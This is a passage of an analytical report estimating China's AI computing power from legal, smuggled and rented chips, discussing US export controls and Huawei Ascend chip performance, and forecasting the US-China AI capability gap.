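The figure for legal imports is fairly reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The figures for smuggled and rented chips are much less certain, and together they make up half of the total.

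### Legal imports

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the export controls, rates chips by *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

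In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It refused nearly all applications. Nvidia's A100 was just over both limits, so Nvidia slowed the links between chips on the A100 and H100 and sold the slower versions in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 could do as much arithmetic as the H100, and DeepSeek used it to train V3.

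BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of link speed, so that a fast chip needed a licence whatever its links were like. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but very fast memory. BIS required a licence for the H20 as well in April 2025. By then Chinese buyers had legally acquired the following, by ChinaTalk's count:

| Chip | On sale in China until | Chips | H100-equivalents |
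|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD chips | Various dates | 36,000 | 22,000 |

H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so they understate the usefulness of the H20, which reads its memory about 20% faster than an H100. Measured by memory speed, China's H20s were equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s. They would be poor for training a large model but very good for running one.

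#### Beijing's restrictions and the H200

The American ban on the H20 lasted about three months. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. The US government lifted the ban that month, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip, presumably to protect demand for Huawei's chips.

In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider applications for stronger chips if their TPP was below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the Compute Law Blog. Nvidia's H200 qualified, since it does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100. The newer B200 did not qualify because its TPP is about 36,000.

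The rule capped exports at half of the computing power shipped to American customers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Its text in the Federal Register also required an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the exporter to list any Chinese companies that would use the chips remotely. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* adds that the chips were subject to a 25% tariff.

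The Council on Foreign Relations had warned that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make before 2028 or 2029. Actual sales were far smaller. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 H200s. The sales were about 2% of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia earned from data centres that quarter.

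Even these sales have ended. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company would no longer ship licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecasts.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This figure combines two estimates, one based on chips that went missing outside China and the other on chips on sale inside it.

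Epoch compiled public allegations from 2024 and 2025 about the missing chips. The allegations cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that computing power. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. In the other, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

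Epoch reduced these figures because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then guessed what share of smuggling is detected. Its central guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10% to 80%. The detection rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. Every 100,000 detected H100-equivalents would imply a total of 1 million at a rate of 10%, 400,000 at 25% and 125,000 at 80%. Epoch's median by this method is 530,000.

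The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so sellers advertise, and reporters found roughly 70 to 100 of them in 2024. Epoch assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It also assumed that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers. The median estimate is 700,000.

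Epoch gave more weight to the estimate based on missing chips, but the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the seller-based estimate. Epoch acknowledges that this is a side effect of averaging two distributions with long upper tails. Averaging also makes the combined range narrower than either original range, which isn't fully justified because the two estimates partly rely on the same cases and so aren't independent.

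#### Other estimates

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used that estimate to reach its total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Epoch counts only about a quarter more chips than ChinaTalk but estimates nearly 50% more computing power, mainly because it thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, and a B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

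The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Epoch also borrowed part of its method from CNAS. The estimates are sensitive to individual cases, too. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when the Supermicro allegations became public.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because the exporter has to hide the destination from officials outside China, while the Chinese importer is breaking no Chinese law and has little reason to lie.

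At the prices in the Supermicro case, the missing $3.2 billion would have bought about 180,000 H100-equivalents, just over a quarter of Epoch's median. Some of the difference could have innocent causes, since customs offices often disagree about goods that travel through a third country, and not every server contains AI chips. The chips may also be the same ones that appear in the known cases, so they shouldn't be added to the total. But the data make it hard to argue that smuggling is negligible.

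C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit trade, also found that government records and trade data "almost certainly understate" how many chips smugglers divert. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the problem to senators in December.

A smuggled chip may be less useful than a legal one, because Nvidia will not repair it. Many sellers also deal in dozens or hundreds of chips at a time, quantities that are more useful to a company running a model than to a lab that needs thousands of chips in one place. But the largest alleged schemes moved tens of thousands of chips, enough for a big training run if one buyer got them all.

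### Chips rented abroad

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed an American licence to receive advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Without one, a Chinese company could not buy B200s even for its own data centre in Malaysia. But it could generally rent them from another company, which made renting the easiest legal way to use Nvidia's best chips.

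In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on rented Nvidia chips and planned to take the models home, according to a *Wall Street Journal* investigation described by Fortune (2025). Other deals were larger and less secretive. ByteDance rented over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Norway through a subsidiary in Singapore, according to Morales (2026). That subsidiary provided 73% of the 2025 revenue of Nscale, the British company that ran the data centre.

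Tencent, the Chinese company behind WeChat, reportedly agreed to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle in Southeast Asia for about $7 billion over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That works out at about $1.60 per chip per hour. Neither company has said which chips they are, but if each is at least as powerful as an H100, the deal would give Tencent more computing power than the Huawei data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China.

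ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers rent about a million H100-equivalents. It started from known or reported sites, including a cluster that ByteDance uses in the Malaysian state of Johor, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. Cloud companies don't publish how much they rent to these customers, so the true figure could easily be half or double the estimate.

The delay in sending data between China and the data centres doesn't seem to be a serious obstacle to using these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk also cites it as a reason to doubt that they are much use. During training, chips constantly exchange data with each other, but they are all in the same building. The developer only has to deliver the training data and collect the finished model, which the engineers in Malaysia could do with hard drives. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad are probably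 a bigger obstacle.

#### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains how the rule works in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so renting through a subsidiary in Singapore no longer avoids the rule.

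"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330

The limit is low enough to rule out training a leading model. With 760 H100s, a developer would need about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3, and more than ten years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations at 40% of the chips' maximum speed. Tencent's 100,000 chips would be more than 100 times the limit.

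A customer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between several sites, because the rule counts data centres together if they are linked to share work. But a Chinese company could rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites. This wouldn't help with a large training run, but it could be quite useful for answering users' questions, since each site can handle its own users.

The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. An owner that starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit may need a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they may face restrictions on buying more chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's statements about the legality of earlier deals contestable, so lawyers may argue about past rentals as well as future ones.

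A separate part of the rule, aimed at smuggling, requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned data centres. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, and some cloud companies will probably ask it to raise the threshold.

#### The defence bill

Congress is considering measures that would be harder for a later administration to reverse. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House's final version of the annual defence bill included three of them and that Congress was on track to pass it within days:

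- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict remote access to advanced chips and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, including ASML's.

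The ban on Blackwell sales would change little at first, because BIS does not allow them now. It would mainly stop the president from approving them, as the administration did with the H200. Tracking could matter more, because the smuggling estimates depend heavily on how many diversions go unnoticed. According to Faisal, Nvidia has already announced that cloud companies outside the United States must install software that can track its chips.

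A similar measure failed in 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got Congress to remove the Gain AI Act, another limit on chip sales, from that year's defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections after lawmakers added the current measures in July.

### How much China has in total

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure covers Huawei's chips and the Nvidia and AMD chips that Chinese companies bought legally, but not smuggled or rented chips. Epoch's later figure of about 10% covers computing power that has ended up in China since 2022, whoever owns it and however it got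 there.

Adding up ChinaTalk's estimates one source at a time, and dividing by a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, shows how the percentages fit together:

| Chips counted | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus chips from other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
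| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

With Epoch's higher estimate of smuggling, the share in the third row would be 10%. The match with Epoch's figure is encouraging because Epoch based that figure on customs records. Chinese customs would have recorded many of the smuggled servers as ordinary imports, as they apparently did with those from Malaysia.

Two other checks support a total of this size. A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the computing power needed to train and run China's models and also got about 2.8 million. The analysts did not compare their work until they had finished, but both their ranges are wide, so the close match is partly luck. A reader also pointed ChinaTalk to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals 1.6 million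 H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million in the third row.

The 14% figure is the best guide to what Chinese developers could use before the new rule, and the 9% or 10% figure is the best guide to what they can keep if they lose access to foreign data centres. The 5% figure is useful for comparing companies. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, roughly five times the 5% owned by all Chinese companies together.

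### The largest sites

National totals are a poor guide to whether a country can carry out one very large training run, which needs many chips in the same place. The gap between China and America is wider at the level of single data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% as much computing power as Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

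Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $6.4 billion. Much of the evidence comes from satellite images, where spinning fans on a building's cooling towers show up as coloured smears, a sign that the equipment inside is running. Epoch estimated each building's power from its cooling equipment and combined this with company statements and the efficiency of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

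Horinger is growing quickly, from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch expects another building to raise this to 104,000 by the end of December. Growth should then slow, with 141,000 projected for early 2028.

If 81,000 H100-equivalents is 7% of Colossus 2, the American site has almost 1.2 million. That is about as much computing power as all the chips in the first row of the table above, though the table describes China nearly a year earlier.

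Electricity does not fully explain the difference. Epoch AI put Colossus 2's computing equipment at 946 megawatts in September 2026, so Horinger uses 18% as much power but provides only 7% as much computing. Huawei's older chips need about 2.6 times as much electricity for the same rated performance. China can partly make up for this by building more power stations, but it would still need many more chips.

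Even so, Horinger is in theory large enough to train a frontier model. If all of its chips worked on one job at 40% of their maximum speed, they could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks, compared with two and a half days for Colossus 2.

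## Judging whether Chinese chips can train and run leading models

The estimate that Huawei's Horinger data centre could complete 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks assumes that its chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. Huawei has reported 30% for a large mixture-of-experts model. At that rate, the same job would take about seven weeks.

### From rated speed to usable speed

The share of the rated speed that goes into useful training is called *utilisation*:

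utilisation = 6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (chips × rated speed)

When chips train a mixture-of-experts model, much of their unused capacity is time spent waiting for tokens from other chips, and a chip with a heavily used expert delays the others. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes how Huawei reduced this waiting for a model with 718 billion parameters. Huawei overlapped data transfers with calculation, and moved experts between chips when it predicted that some chips would be overloaded. Utilisation rose from 18.9% on about 4,000 Ascend chips to 30.0% on about 6,000.

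The 30% figure may be too high. The model has 39 billion active parameters and processed 1.46 million tokens a second, so by the formula above each chip did about 57 trillion useful operations a second. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) rates the Ascend 910B, the chip the team designed the model for, at 376 trillion, which would put utilisation at only 15%. The formula leaves out some of the work in attention, and Huawei may have used a lower rating for the chip. Utilisation figures from two developers are comparable only if both count the same operations.

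Failures also slow long training runs. The chips exchange updates after every training step, so one broken chip can stop all of them. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. The developer then has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives utilisation as 21% while pre-training ran steadily but 18% on average, because the system took time to get back up to speed after restarts.

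#### CANN and CUDA

Software can matter as much as the chip. Epoch AI cites a test of a rack of Nvidia's GB300s, which combine B300 chips with Nvidia's general-purpose processors. The rack generated 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another.

Huawei's CANN translates a neural network's operations into instructions for Ascend chips, as CUDA does for Nvidia's. CUDA is more than ten years older. In 2025, Blablová and Rahman described CANN as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs. Huawei was sending engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their code to CANN.

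Weak software may also explain why the Ascend 910C performed only 60% as well as an H100 in DeepSeek's tests. Blablová and Rahman applied that 60% to the H100's rated speed and concluded that the 910C reaches about 80% of its own rated speed. But they also cite measurements in which the H100 reached only 70–75% of its rated speed. If DeepSeek compared actual speeds, the 910C reached 56–60% of its rated speed.

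Analysts disagree about how good CANN is now. Epoch AI still puts it years behind CUDA, but Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed". They tested an Ascend 950PR and studied code that DeepSeek released in September to make six of its programming tools work on Ascend. Both assessments could be right, because DeepSeek wrote this code for its own models. Developers with similar models can reuse it, but those with unusual designs will have to write more themselves. The Ascend 950 should make code easier to move from Nvidia's chips, because it supports CUDA's style of programming and earlier Ascends did not.

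### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work almost as one machine. The table compares it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, using figures from Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
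| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| 16-bit operations per second | 300 quadrillion | 180 quadrillion |
| Data each chip can send per second | 0.4 terabytes | 0.9 terabytes |
| Power | About 4 times as much | – |

Huawei's system has more than five times as many chips, does 1.7 times as much arithmetic and has 2.1 times the total memory bandwidth. But it uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation, or 2.6 times according to *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

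The most impressive part is the *non-blocking* network, in which every chip can send data at full speed at the same time. Twelve racks hold the chips, and the other four hold only switches. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Huawei's engineers report that chips exchange data less than 3% more slowly between machines than within one. In Nvidia's system, bandwidth falls by a factor of nine when data leaves the 72-chip rack.

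A large, fast network is especially useful for mixture-of-experts models. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek's R1 with its experts spread over 160 chips, or 320 dies, so that each die held only one expert.

This may not work as well in Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which connects up to 8,192 chips. Huawei can't build a non-blocking network of that size, so it groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a pod, and eight pods into the full system. It advertises a bandwidth equivalent to 1 terabyte a second in each direction per chip, but this is only how fast a chip can send data into the network. Congestion may delay data on its way to a distant chip. The software therefore has to keep the heaviest communication between neighbouring chips. Epoch AI says Huawei has not published the figures that would show how well the system performs when that isn't possible.

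### Why running a model is easier than training one

A chip with slow memory can still be fast if it uses each number it fetches many times. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If each parameter takes up one byte and the chip processes several tokens together, then:

operations per byte read ≈ 2 × tokens processed together

The Ascend 950DT can do 1,000 trillion operations and move 4 trillion bytes to or from memory each second. To keep its arithmetic units busy, it has to do 250 operations per byte, which means processing 125 tokens together. The 950PR has slower memory, so it has to process about 310 tokens together.

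A prompt can supply thousands of tokens at once, so both versions should be about equally fast in prefill. In decode, 50 answers supply only 50 tokens at a time, so memory limits both versions and the 950DT is 2.5 times as fast. That is why Huawei makes one version for each stage. (The calculation ignores the KV cache. A mixture-of-experts model also needs more tokens at once, because each expert processes only some of them.)

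Even the older 910C runs models well. Zuo and colleagues compared its speed on R1 with published results for the H100:

| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 5,655 | 6,288 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 2,172 |

The 910C was about 90% as fast in both stages, although its rated speed is only 79% of the H100's. The paper's abstract gives a higher prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second, but that projection assumes work is divided perfectly evenly between the experts.

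The chip's decode speed also depends on how fast each user needs the output. The chip generated 1,943 tokens a second when each user got about 20 a second. When each user got 67, the total fell to 538, because the chip could serve only 8 users at once instead of 96. A claim about tokens per chip therefore means little without the speed per user.

Training depends more on arithmetic, where Ascend chips are weakest, and the whole cluster has to stay in step. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates how many 950DTs it takes to match one GB300:

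| Measure | 950DTs per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Rated arithmetic speed | About 5 |
| Running a model | About 3 |
| Training a model | 8–10 |

The last two figures are Cunningham's own calculations, not results from side-by-side tests of the two chips. If they are right, the fraction of its rated speed that an Ascend chip reaches in training is only about 50–60% of the fraction a GB300 reaches.

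According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors at a private meeting in July 2026 that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models, but Cunningham estimates that for training, the same chips would be equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. Liang's remark doesn't show how many of the chips had arrived or what DeepSeek was using them for.

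### Models running on Chinese chips

The best evidence that Huawei's chips can run strong models comes from DeepSeek's service. On 1 December 2026 the company published data from two hours of live traffic for V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged about 98,000 tokens. The median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

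These are good speeds for users, but the chips had to process far fewer input tokens than the length of the requests suggests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), says that 97.2% of the input was already cached from earlier requests, which left only about 2,800 new tokens per request. The report gives prefill speeds per chip of 26,030 tokens a second without the cache and 929,600 with it, but the second number is the first divided by 2.8%, the share of tokens that were new.

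The same report's headline also presents 138 tokens a second as the output of one chip, but that is the speed of one answer. A chip can work on many answers at once, so its total output could be much higher. Judging how well Ascends replace Nvidia's chips would require knowing how many chips were used and how many users they served at once. DeepSeek has published the code, so other companies with Ascend 950s can run their own tests.

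MiniMax has made the bolder claim that M4 generates 1,589 tokens a second per Huawei Ascend 950DT, as many as rival models generate on an Nvidia GB300 (Downing, *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals*, 2026). But this comparison changes the model as well as the chip. MiniMax designed M4 to save HBM by keeping part of its KV cache on solid-state drives, and a model that needs less HBM could be faster on Nvidia's chips too. Running M4 on both chips, at the same speed per user, would be a fairer test.

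### Models trained on Chinese chips

DeepSeek's attempt to train R2, the planned successor to R1, is the best-known failure. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips even with Huawei's engineers helping on site, and went back to Nvidia. This account is second-hand and does not show how much of the problem was the software, the network or the chips themselves.

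Huawei had already trained large models on Ascend. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes one with 135 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. This took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as DeepSeek-V3. The chips could therefore handle a large run when Huawei also designed the model. DeepSeek's failure suggests that they were not yet ready for outside developers.

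Later claims often concern only part of the work. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Huawei hardware. That is poor evidence for similar claims about its much larger language models. When DeepSeek released V4 in April, Reuters reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips, but Huawei did not specify which stage.

In June the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to post-train DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, which is more demanding than adjusting a few, but DeepSeek had already pre-trained the model. Even the South China Morning Post's *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) noted that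 Chinese chipmakers were struggling with training.

#### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has made the strongest claim so far. Its LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active. Meituan says it trained the model from scratch on 50,000 domestic chips, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. Meituan's model page, *LongCat-2.0*, says that the full training run used "millions of accelerator-days" and more than 35 trillion tokens, and that the company never had to return to an earlier version of the model.

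The numbers are plausible. Training would take about 10²⁵ operations, nearly as many as Pangu Ultra took. Cunningham assumes 30% utilisation, allows for time lost to failures, and gets 1.7 million accelerator-days, or about 33 days on 50,000 chips. "Millions" of accelerator-days suggests at least two million, or 40 days on the same number of chips. If utilisation was nearer the 15% calculated above for Huawei's own model, the run would have taken more than two months.

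Meituan has not said which chips it used. xyzlabs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* repeats the common inference that they were similar to the Ascend 910C. Cunningham argues more convincingly for the older 910B or something like it. Meituan said its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes, while the 910C has 128.

xyzlabs also reports that daily failures fell by more than 70% and that utilisation rose by a factor of 1.5. Without the starting figures, these improvements don't show how reliable or efficient the cluster was. A fall from 100 failures a day to 30 and a fall from 10 to 3 are both 70%.

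Meituan says LongCat-2.0 matches GPT-5.5 and other leading models on some coding and agent tests. According to Cunningham, it performed closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, in outside tests. If Meituan's account is accurate, the training run is good evidence that a Chinese company can pre-train a very large model on Chinese chips, but not that it can train a leading model on them.

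#### A model as large as Kimi K3

Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a pre-training run like Kimi K3's in 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of GB300s would need about five days. Moonshot has not published how many tokens it used to train K3, so Cunningham uses LongCat's figure of 35 trillion.

The final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power that goes into developing a model. Cunningham thinks a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year to complete the whole project. Huawei could supply that many, but only by giving one customer a large share of its best chips.

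DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on the Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If it succeeds and V5 is close to the frontier, that will be much stronger evidence than LongCat-2.0 that Chinese chips can train leading models.

### Questions to ask about the next claim

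When a developer says that it trained a model on Chinese chips, the answers to these questions determine how much the claim means:

1. Which stage of training does it cover? Pre-training from scratch is a much harder test than reinforcement learning, which is largely inference.
2. Which chips did the developer use, and how many? Even "Ascend 950" is not specific enough. Shan and Patel found many variants with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, partly because Huawei finds a use for parts that miss the full specification.
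3. How long did the run take, and on how many tokens? These figures, with the number of active parameters, allow anyone to calculate the utilisation. If LongCat-2.0 took 100 days on 50,000 Ascend 910Bs, for example, the chips averaged only 6% of their rated speed.
4. What else did the developer use? It may have tested its ideas on Nvidia chips, started from another company's model or trained on an American model's outputs. Meituan's statement about the "full training run" does not necessarily cover earlier experiments.
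5. How good is the model on tests that the developer didn't choose? Finishing a long run shows that the cluster is reliable, but a leading model also has to do well on held-out tests.

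## Forecasting whether the gap will close or widen

Trend lines that scaling01 drew in July 2026 show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis' index, which mostly measures everyday usefulness, but never overtaking them on Epoch's ECI. Because the forecast depends so much on the choice of index, it helps to ask what would have to happen for each forecast to come true.

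### The case for closing

By yaroslavvb's count, the lag of open-weight models on the usefulness index fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2.2 and 3.4 months in the spring and early summer of 2026. If scaling01's trend for individual companies holds, Moonshot will pass Anthropic in February 2027. Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models take to catch up halved in earlier cycles. If it halves again in the next one, it will fall from 4.8 months to about ten weeks.

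This case wrongly treats catching up and overtaking as the same process. Copying and distillation can bring a lab close to the leader, but as Epoch AI points out, the lab can overtake the leader only with better methods of its own. If Chinese labs have caught up mainly by copying and distilling, then whatever the trend line shows, their progress should slow as they approach the frontier.

One such extrapolation, Dborin's *Prediction*, used Artificial Analysis' index to forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, the best open-weight model was level with an American model from three months earlier, and on the index itself it scored 47 to Claude Fable 5.2's 65. The gap had been only 3 points six weeks earlier, when Kimi K3.1 Pro had just come out, so forecasts of parity look most plausible just after a Chinese release.

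### The case for a steady lag

The record since 2023 suggests a lag of several months on broad tests, fluctuating without a clear trend. Epoch AI thinks this is because the ratio between the two countries' computing power has also changed little. In April 2026 it expected little narrowing over the next two or three years, but was much less sure about later years.

A simple model shows why a constant ratio would produce a constant lag. Suppose a model's ability depends on *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods. A follower with the same methods and fewer chips reaches the leader's old level once growth has made up the difference:

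lag in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If computing power triples every year, and efficiency improves at one of the two rates that Ho and colleagues estimated, effective compute grows 8.5-fold or 18-fold a year. The lags are then:

| American advantage in computing power | Lag in months |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 5–6 |
| 6 times | 7–10 |
| 12 times | 10–14 |
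| 17 times | 12–16 |

An American chip advantage of six or seven times is about right for 2026, and the model's predicted lag is close to Epoch's historical average of seven months. The match is partly luck, because the model leaves out distillation, which shortens the lag, and the time that methods take to spread, which lengthens it. It also treats each country as a single lab. Still, the model shows that doubling the American advantage adds only three or four months to the lag.

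### The case for widening

A lab that is short of chips can run fewer experiments and fewer large training runs, and its models generate less practice data for reinforcement learning. Customers also compete with researchers for the same chips. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that meeting daily demand already took up most of Chinese labs' computing power. He thought American labs had 10 to 100 times as much, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026). A lab that cannot serve many users also sees fewer real tasks. Interconnects expects this to become more important, because American companies can use tasks from products such as Claude Code to improve their agents.

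Speakers at the same conference saw less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American labs within three to five years. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful and pointed to China's success with electric vehicles. But he thought Chinese researchers were better at improving existing approaches than at taking the risks needed to find new ones.

The new limits on rented chips could make the shortage much worse. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) estimates that strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, together with an end to H200 sales, would raise the American advantage from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times (November 2026). With a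 year between releases, its newest major model would be six months old on average, up from three. That alone would add three months to the average lag, unless another Chinese lab released something better in between.

Newer chips may already have helped the American side. Tunguz (2026), an investor, attributes a jump in the performance of American models partly to the first training runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The timing fits, but better designs arrived in the same period. The evidence about model size is weaker. scaling01 repeats a rumour that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, over three times as many as Kimi K3, and says several other American companies are working on models that large. Kaplan's figures for the 2026 Claude models suggest that size is not the main source of Anthropic's progress, although Mythos may be an exception.

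Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the boldest forecast, arguing that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both policies. In the simple model above, a 12-month lead requires 8.5 to 18 times as much computing power, which Rhodium's strict scenario could provide. A 24-month lead requires 72 to 324 times as much. Chips alone are very unlikely to provide that, so the upper half of Anthropic's range depends on American labs keeping their methods secret or on AI speeding up their research.

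### How forecasts from 2025 turned out

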